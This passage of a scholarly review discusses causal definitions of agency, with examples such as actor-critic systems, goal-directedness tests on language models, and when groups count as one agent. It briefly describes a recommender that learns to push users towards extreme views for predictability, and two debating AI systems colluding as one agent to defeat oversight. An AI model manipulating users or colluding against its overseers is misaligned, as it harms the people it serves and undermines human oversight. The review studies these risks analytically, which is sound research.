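Suppose action 1 brings a reward of 5 and action 2 a reward of 8. A well-trained critic predicts 5 and 8, so the actor chooses action 2. Then the world changes so that action 2 brings only 3. If the experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor keeps choosing action 2, so no arrow runs directly from how the world works to the actor's rule. If the critic can learn, its predictions become 5 and 3, and the actor switches to action 1. The world therefore influences the actor's rule through the critic's rule. The procedure labels both A and Q as decisions, and because they serve different utilities, it counts them as belonging to two agents.

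A modeller might instead draw the critic as the only agent and treat the actor as part of its environment. Kenton and colleagues report that Christiano had used this graph to question whether such diagrams are reliable guides to a system's incentives. The usual test for a graph with one agent is that the agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path from its decision to its utility. In the critic-only graph, the path from Q to W passes through neither the state nor the reward, so someone relying on the graph would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either of them. The system as a whole settles on whichever action brings the most reward, and changes the state of the world to get it.

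The two-agent graph avoids this mistake, but the usual test only applies to graphs with one agent. A coarser graph gives the expected answer. It leaves out the critic and contains only A → S → R, with the reward as the utility, so the state and the reward are both on the path. Kenton and colleagues said, without proving it, that this graph was also accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues proved it in 2026 by showing that every change to the mechanisms of the coarse model corresponds to a change in the detailed one, and that the two models then agree on the variables they share. So the pair pursues a goal that neither part has on its own, although the responses of the two parts fully account for this.

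A variable that never responds to anything still maximises a utility that is the same whatever happens, so it would trivially count as an agent. To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances. They then prove that a unit can be a non-trivial agent only if at least one of the mechanisms that make it up responds to something, provided the coarser model preserves every difference in what the unit observes.

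#### A recommender and its model of the user

Kenton and colleagues also discuss systems that recommend content online. A system rewarded for clicks might learn to push people towards extreme views, because that makes them easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user *predicts*, so that it would gain nothing by changing the actual user. In the graph for this proposal, no path runs from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the predicted clicks.

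But engineers commonly build such a model from records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to what they were shown, the records would change, and so would the model's predictions and the system's recommendations. The system's policy would then respond to how its recommendations change people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence on the user. Unlike an ordinary graph, a graph with mechanism variables shows whether the engineers built the model this way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only if no mechanisms other than decision rules have incoming arrows.

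#### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to test how well a country can be treated as one agent. They divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, and the citizens voted on how much their own country should pollute. Each citizen benefited from their country's pollution but was harmed by the world's total. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels as if each country were a single agent with its own preferences. They compared these predictions with the assumption that pollution levels would stay the same.

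The results depended on the voting method. When each country chose the median of what its citizens wanted, treating countries as agents reduced the error by 88.6 per cent. Under a scheme that charges voters for the costs they impose on others, it reduced the error by 95 per cent. When a randomly picked citizen decided for the country, the predictions were 9.3 per cent worse than assuming no change. This makes sense because a country whose policy depends on a lottery has no stable preferences to guide its behaviour. The simulation assumed that every citizen responds in the best way, so it tests when agents combine into a larger agent, not whether real voters are agents.

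### Agents as systems that a goal describes briefly

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, also start from Dennett but define agents without any experiments. An observer can describe a system as a device, by giving a rule that turns its inputs into outputs. The observer can also describe it as an agent, by naming a goal and assuming that the system mostly does whatever serves that goal best. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is:

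P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + V)

G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over possible agents, and V is the same average over possible devices. In the most general version, each extra bit in the description of an agent or device halves its weight in the average.

The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Described mechanically, it is a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, but "it wants to win at go" describes it in a few words. By contrast, Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola.

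Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The devices they considered react only to the square ahead and the last move. The agents head for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigns to what the triangle did, so lower numbers are better.

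| What the triangle does | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
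| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference in cost makes "agent" about 940 times more probable than "device". The triangle that changes course counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. If agents can't switch goals, its cost as an agent rises to 92.1, and it counts as a device.

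Kenton and colleagues have two objections. The first is that the method can't work when a system has very few possible behaviours. The mouse's whole policy is "go right", and no goal can be described more briefly. Watching for longer doesn't help, because "go right" also describes a thousand trips. The causal definition still works, because even a rule this simple can change when the cheese moves.

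The second objection is that compression depends only on what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident. Kenton and colleagues' example is the rock in the pipe, but Orseau and colleagues would probably count the rock as a device, because "it stays where it is" is already a very short description.

The objection succeeds with a better example, a long list of go moves that someone produced by rolling dice and that, by an enormous fluke, wins every game. "It wants to win" is much shorter than the list, so a machine that follows the list is an agent by the compression test. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the machine would still play the same moves.

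Compression has the advantage that an observer can use it on a system nobody can experiment on. If the observer can experiment, the two approaches become more similar. The observer could record the machine's play under both sets of rules and look for the shortest description of the whole record. The description "It wants to win" would then predict the wrong moves in half the games.

### Degrees of response

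The causal definition gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) considers this a weakness and proposes a score instead. The score is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Take a mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of the probability we assign to its moves is −0.50 if we suppose it wants cheese and −0.69 if we toss a coin, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

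This score is easier to apply than Kenton and colleagues' procedure. MacDermott and colleagues computed it for a simulated walker that had to avoid a cliff. But the score covers only the circumstances in which someone observed the system. If the cheese has always been on the right, a mouse that wants cheese gets the same score as one that likes the right-hand square. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton and colleagues' could separate true goals from spurious ones.

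Adaptation can also come in degrees. *Agency from a causal perspective* proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well its new behaviour works, and the range of changes it can handle. A person who feels cold puts on a coat within minutes, whereas a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, base what they call functional agency, which they also treat as a matter of degree, on the causal definition. They add the condition that the system can represent how its actions are related to outcomes. Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't mention representation and requires only that the policy would change, however the change comes about.

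Ohmura and colleagues consider this a fault. They group Kenton and colleagues with others who model agents from outside, and object that predicting what a system does doesn't explain the mechanism behind it. This is only partly fair, because an arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule is a causal claim, not just a prediction, and an experimenter tests it by moving the cheese. But Ohmura and colleagues are right that the arrow doesn't show what happens inside the mouse. The same graph could describe both a mouse that pictures where the cheese is and one that only repeats what has worked before.

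### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to ask similar questions about language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent's behaviour stays the same when the layout of a grid changes but the task remains equally difficult. It also examines the agent's internal activity for signs of how far away it takes the goal to be and what it plans to do next.

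A system that fails to adapt may not care about the outcome, or it may be unable to work out what would be better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier definitions, including Kenton and colleagues', for not separating the two. They compare a model's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

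goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best possible with its abilities − random)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 14 centimetres on average, and the model's abilities would allow 18. If it builds 17, its goal-directedness score is 3/4, because it achieved three of the four centimetres it could have added to the random average. To estimate those abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of the task separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They ran the tests in March and April 2025, on models that are now old, and found that most fell short of full goal-directedness. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

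*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes closest of these experiments to the causal definition, because it changes only the consequences of success. Seven language models received pairs of prompts for the same task, such as writing an essay or a translation. The prompts in each pair differed only in what success would lead to, such as which country's people would be saved. Judges who couldn't see the consequences then decided which piece was better. If the models were working to bring about those outcomes, their work should have been better when success led to the outcome they preferred. The paper instead reports a gap between the models' preferences and the quality of their work, which its title calls a "utility-behavior gap".

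By the causal definition, a model whose work doesn't respond to a consequence isn't making its decisions for the sake of that consequence. It could still be an agent with respect to something else, such as completing the task it was given. A lack of response can also have other explanations. The model may not have believed that an essay would save anybody, in which case changing the prompt didn't change what the model expected. Or it may have been writing as well as it could for both prompts, so that preferring one outcome couldn't improve its work.

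## Where the causal definition depends on the modeller

A modeller has to choose which variables to measure before looking for decisions by experiment. Kenton and colleagues call this choice a frame and accept that it affects their procedure's results. If the modeller leaves out a decision but includes the variables it directly affects, the procedure labels those variables as decisions. Likewise, it labels the direct causes of a utility as utilities if the modeller includes them but leaves out the utility itself.

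### A thermometer and its blueprint

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer (B), the thermometer that someone builds from it (T), and whether its readings are correct (C). The graph is B → T → C, but a modeller might include only two of the variables.

| Variables in the model | Labelled a decision | Labelled a utility |
|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | Blueprint | Correct readings |
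| T and C | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| B and T | Blueprint | Thermometer |

When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and its readings, it shows that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the builders read blueprints by another convention, or if people measured temperature on another scale. In both cases, the designer changes the blueprint to keep the readings correct. A modeller who leaves out the blueprint finds that a change of scale leads to a different thermometer, and takes the thermometer to be the decision. A modeller who leaves out the readings finds that the blueprint depends on the builders' convention, as if the designer simply wanted a certain kind of thermometer.

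These results are consistent. In the full graph, T's mechanism is how the thermometer depends on the blueprint, and this dependence stays the same when the scale changes. Without the blueprint, T has no cause in the model, so its mechanism is just the probability of each kind of thermometer, which does change with the scale. Kenton and colleagues consider all three labellings reasonable, since someone did decide to produce a particular kind of thermometer. But the graph of T and C doesn't show that the thermometer is an agent. The label shows only that something adapted to the consequences, either at that point in the graph or earlier.

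A narrow choice of variables can also exclude every action an agent can still take. MacDermott and colleagues say that if Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a model of the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden.

Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, complains that existing causal frameworks give no guidance on which variables to use. Kenton and colleagues do offer some rules. It should be clear how to measure and set each variable and mechanism. A variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. The last rule means that a graph can't have separate nodes for Ruth's raising her arm and her arm's rising, because she can't have raised her arm if it stayed down. Lewis similarly requires that two events be distinct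 for one to cause the other.

Such rules exclude some bad models but leave many acceptable ones. Kenton (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, describes the procedure as finding agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", a qualification the 2022 abstract lacked.

Merging variables can change whether a model contains any agents. In the discussion under Kenton and colleagues' online summary of the article, Kenton expected that merging could change the number of agents but not whether there are any, though he had no results to support this. In the following counterexample, Ruth wants a motion to pass and Omar wants it to fail. A lottery decides the outcome, and each vote in favour changes the motion's chances by the same amount.

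- If votes in favour raise the chances, Ruth votes for the motion and Omar votes against it.
- If someone changes the lottery so that votes in favour lower the chances, they swap.
- If votes make no difference, they fall back on habit, and again Ruth votes for it and Omar against.

Exactly one vote is cast in favour every time, so a modeller who records only the total will find nothing that responds to the lottery, even though both friends do. The case is contrived, but it shows that merging variables can hide agents completely.

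### Thermostats, frozen policies and language models

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already installed will still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

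Kenton and colleagues say the same about software that learns by reward. Once training is over, the learned policy is usually frozen, so if its actions start to have different effects, it won't adapt unless it is retrained. The agent is therefore generally the policy together with its training process, not the policy alone. They admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

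The thermostat case differs from the thermometer case because its two verdicts are about different things, so both can be true whatever frame anyone uses. Likewise, a car weighs more with its driver in it, but that doesn't make weight relative.

The frame matters again when we ask what counts as a change of policy. A thermostat turns the heating on when it is cold and off when it is warm, applying the same decision rule to different observations. Likewise, a program that has learned to look for cheese and go towards it, and is no longer being trained, will turn left when the cheese is on the left without any change in its rule. To apply the definition, we have to separate changes in what a system observes from changes in how the world works.

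#### Telling a language model about new consequences

Language models make this separation difficult. Their weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while people use them, so the models look like frozen policies. Yet a user can change their behaviour by describing new consequences in the prompt. MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last and highest group, partly because people can teach them some things in the prompt.

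Suppose a model answers questions from a library's readers. Its instructions say on Monday that readers find long answers useless, and on Tuesday that they find short ones useless. It gives short answers on Monday and long ones on Tuesday. A modeller could describe this in two ways:

- *The instructions are something the model observes.* Its decision rule then gives an answer for every combination of instructions and question. The weights determine that rule, which is the same on both days, so the model isn't an agent.
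- *The instructions are how the model finds out what its answers will lead to.* Only the questions are observations. Its rule is "answer briefly" on Monday and "answer at length" on Tuesday, so the rule responds to the consequences. If the response also disappears when length no longer matters to anyone, the model is an agent.

The same choice arises with people. Kenton and colleagues say their method reliably classifies humans as agents, because people usually adapt once they know about a change, and it is easy to tell them about one in ordinary language. But telling Ruth something also gives her an observation. If we counted everything she has heard as an observation, we could describe her by a single rule that takes her whole history and gives her vote, and that rule might never change. Anyone who counts Ruth as an agent because she responds to what people tell her should also count a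 language model that responds in the same way. It makes no difference to the definition whether the response involves new weights or only new text in the prompt.

Ruth and the model do differ in how long the response lasts. Ruth would remember Tuesday's instructions on Wednesday, but a model with fixed weights and no stored notes won't act on them unless they are in the prompt again. So a language model may count as an agent over one conversation but not over the lifetime of its weights.

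The argument also assumes that models respond to consequences, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the 2026 experiments on preferences and incentives, the seven models did not produce better work when success would lead to outcomes they preferred. In any case, an experimenter who changes only the prompt changes what the model reads without changing how the world works. The definition requires both to change together, as they did when the chair decided the library's funding and then announced it.

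### Agents that the procedure merges or misses

Even with a good choice of variables, the procedure can go wrong if it can't sort decisions and utilities into one cluster for each agent. Kenton and colleagues give two examples.

In the first example, a robot helps a person but can't observe what she wants, so it has to infer this from her actions. Each acts twice, and they share one utility, which depends on her preferences and all four actions. Because all four decisions serve the same utility, the procedure assigns them to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues think the arrows are correct but the grouping is wrong. They suggest a future version might check whether the decision rules in a group depend on one another in a cycle. A single agent's rules should not form a cycle if it remembers enough of what it has done and seen, so a cycle would suggest more than one agent.

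In the other example, an agent's act doesn't affect the agent's own utility. Suppose Ruth sometimes leaves a cake for Omar at the allotment, and Omar waters her beans when he comes. He has to decide whether to come before he can know if there is a cake, so that day's cake can't affect his decision. But if he knows that she usually leaves one, he comes more often, so her *habit* of leaving cakes gets her beans watered. The causal path runs from her decision rule to his, then to his visit and the beans.

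The procedure misses this path because it holds Omar's rule fixed while testing Ruth's. A cake then gains her nothing, so her rule doesn't change with how much watering helps the beans. The procedure therefore labels both the cake and the beans as ordinary chance variables and doesn't identify Ruth as an agent. Kenton and colleagues' assumptions exclude agents who plan in this way, but people often do, as when they keep a promise for the sake of their reputation.

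#### Carey's objection

Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of agents, raises a more basic problem in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary. The definition works well once someone has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but physical systems don't come already divided that way. We need to know what counts as a policy, and which of its causes count as representing the system's influence on the world. Is a spinal reflex a policy? Does an ant fight because it represents a wish to save its queen, and how accurate would its beliefs about the battle have to be? Carey suspects that these questions have no objectively right answers, and concludes that the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

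Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the article, replies that a repeated game provides a natural division, as with the two rounds on the gambling machine. Whatever stays the same through a round and can change between rounds belongs to the mechanisms. This is a good answer when the rounds are obvious. But a new round for the language model could begin with every question, conversation or retraining, and the verdict depends on which we choose.

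Everitt says that the reflex and the ant would both be different if they had evolved in a different world, so they inherit their agency from evolution, as a thermostat inherits it from its designers. He would like to distinguish such systems from "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt without a new round of evolution, design or training. Ruth's ability to adapt also comes from evolution and upbringing, but she is the one who uses it when the chair makes his announcement.

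### When a group counts as one agent

The procedure merges the person and the robot because they have the same goal. Jørgensen and colleagues use a stricter test. They treat a group as one agent if a simpler model, with a single rational agent in place of the group, correctly predicts what the group would do under interventions. The test has three steps:

1. Intervene on the mechanisms of the detailed model, for example by changing what the members want, and translate the resulting behaviour into the terms of the simple model.
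2. Translate the intervention itself into the simple model, carry it out there and see what happens.
3. Compare the results. The simple model is valid if they agree for every intervention that it can represent.

This test ignores what goes on in the members' minds, so they don't need to share a goal. Many philosophers require more of a group agent, such as shared intentions.

Sharing a goal isn't enough to make two people count as one agent, either. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each choose between two options. To adapt their example, suppose Ruth and Omar can each spend Saturday repairing the village hall or planting its garden. For both of them, the result is worth 1 if both repair the hall, 2 if both plant the garden and 0 if they split up. Each does best to choose whatever the other chooses, so the detailed model has two equilibria. A single agent in control of both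 people would always choose the garden, so the simple model has only one. Because the models disagree, the pair doesn't count as one agent.

If each of them instead chooses whatever would be best once the other had responded, both go to the garden, and the pair counts as one agent. So whether a group is an agent depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want.

The test also explains why, in the pollution simulation, treating countries as agents worked best under the scheme that charges voters for the costs they impose on others. Each citizen's utility has the form aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from person to person. The sum of all the citizens' utilities has the same form. The scheme chooses the pollution level that maximises this sum, so the country behaves exactly like one agent, and the remaining 5 per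 cent error came from estimating that agent's preferences.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that researchers could apply the test to groups of language-model agents, though they have not tried it. One example is debate, a proposal for overseeing AI in which two systems argue in front of a judge. Debate relies on the two systems being opponents, and could fail if they acted together as one agent with some aim other than finding the truth.

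### Whether every condition of agency is relative

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the whole notion of agency is relative, not just the labelling of variables. They take four conditions of agency mainly from Barandiaran and colleagues, and claim that each requires a prior commitment:

- *Being an individual.* Someone has to draw a boundary around the system. For a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers, and what counts as the program's best policy can change with it.
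- *Being the source of its actions.* This depends on the choice of causal variables. Here they rely on Kenton and colleagues.
- *Having a goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such goals, we need a principle about which ones are meaningful.
- *Adapting.* We have to decide which changes in behaviour count. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but always the same output for the same input, so it is adaptive by one standard and not by another.

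They call the set of four commitments a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to one. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

Abel and colleagues' claim about the source of action has the weakest support. They say that one plausible choice of variables can reveal an agent where another rules it out. But in the thermometer example, the procedure finds an agent with each of the three choices, and only the labels change. The votes for and against the lottery motion would have been a better example. Kenton and colleagues' definition is also about adapting to consequences, not about where an action starts. When Abel and colleagues discuss a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down, they say the wall isn't the source of what happens to it, without first asking which variables to use. They could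 have appealed instead to Albantakis's measure of autonomy, which makes the origin of an action depend on how far back we look.

#### From "depends on a choice" to "arbitrary"

Abel and colleagues also say that the commitments are "arbitrary", but their conclusion that agency is relative to a frame doesn't depend on this further claim. Speed, for example, is relative without being arbitrary. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but choosing one frame over the other doesn't change how the passenger is moving, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other.

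Some frames are also better than others. If a random citizen sets a country's policy, a modeller who treats the country as one agent will predict badly, so choosing that frame is a mistake and not just a matter of preference.

One of Abel and colleagues' own examples counts against treating the choice of frame as arbitrary. They repeat Niels Bohr's remark that a stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on the activity. In that case the activity settles where the boundary goes. They also ask which principles for choosing frames are defensible, and suggest that one might be predictive or explanatory power. If any such principle is correct, the choice isn't arbitrary. They have shown only that the four conditions don't determine the frame by themselves.

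Experiments also narrow the choice of goals. Observation alone cannot establish a system's goal, because any behaviour is consistent with having no preference between outcomes. But suppose an engineer rewires the broken thermostat so that its usual signal now heats the room to 25 degrees. The thermostat still sends that signal, which is evidence that keeping the room at 20 was never its goal.

The modeller still has to choose whether to consider the language model over one conversation or over the lifetime of its weights. The definition doesn't specify which, and the answers differ, so we should say which one we mean. Anybody can test the claim that the model adapts to new consequences within a conversation, and whether it's true doesn't depend on the tester's interests.

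### Agency in a system's own dynamics

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, argue that agency depends on how a system organises itself rather than on an observer's description. They call their proposal a duality framework because it separates the system's own dynamics from an observer's model of them. Under this framework, an agent has to meet two requirements.

The system must compress its many microscopic states into a few larger-scale variables, as a cell does when the level of one signalling molecule reflects many chemical events. Those variables must then constrain what the system's parts do, which completes a loop. Ohmura and colleagues' two-level model has a similar loop, but Horibe and Suzuki don't claim that the upper level adds any new force.

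The system must also generate its own constraints instead of getting them from a designer. This is how the framework classifies several cases:

| System | Compresses its own states | The summary constrains the parts | Generates its own constraints | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Mechanical governor of a steam engine | No | Yes | Not applicable | No |
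| Program that learns to compress data | Yes | No | Not applicable | No |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimal |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maximal |

A language model fails only the last requirement. Horibe and Suzuki argue that engineers shaped its dynamics to match training data and people's ratings, so its goals come from outside. The model would still fail this requirement no matter how flexibly it responded to new consequences.

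Horibe and Suzuki describe the difference as a gap between how the system really works and an observer's model of it, a gap that tends to persist in living things. If this were a gap in prediction, agency would again depend on the observer, because a bacterium would stop being an agent once a biologist had a good enough model of it. They deny that they mean this, and say that how the system's dynamics arose would still matter even if the model matched the system perfectly. But then the definition depends entirely on where the constraints came from and doesn't need the gap.

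*E. coli* shows how hard it is to decide whether a constraint belongs to a system without first choosing what counts as part of that system. When the temperature rises, the bacterium turns down its genes for respiration in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. When experimenters reversed the usual connection between heat and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. Horibe and Suzuki offer this as evidence that the constraint belongs to the bacterium's own organisation. But selection produced the change over generations. No single cell brought it about, any more than a thermostat redesigns itself. If the lineage counts as part of the system, it is hard to see why a language model's training shouldn't.

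Horibe and Suzuki's better argument is about self-maintenance. A bacterium that stops regulating itself falls apart, whereas a language model's weights stay on the disk however badly it answers. That difference doesn't depend on the observer. It also separates the bacterium from the thermostat; under the causal definition, they differ only in how each adapts. But the difference is in what a system needs to survive, and a system could pursue a goal very effectively without having to keep itself in existence. They also acknowledge that the measures they would use to detect the loop are still evaluations from outside.

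A definition can treat agency as a property of the system without requiring the system to maintain itself. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes to measure agency in agents built on language models by how rigid their preferences are, how independently they operate and how long their goals persist, and suggests legal limits on the measured level. Rigid preferences are compatible with the flexibility that the causal definition requires, since an agent that keeps its goal has to change its methods when the old ones stop working. But a regulator measuring how long a goal persists would first have to decide whether the system includes the notes it stores between conversations.
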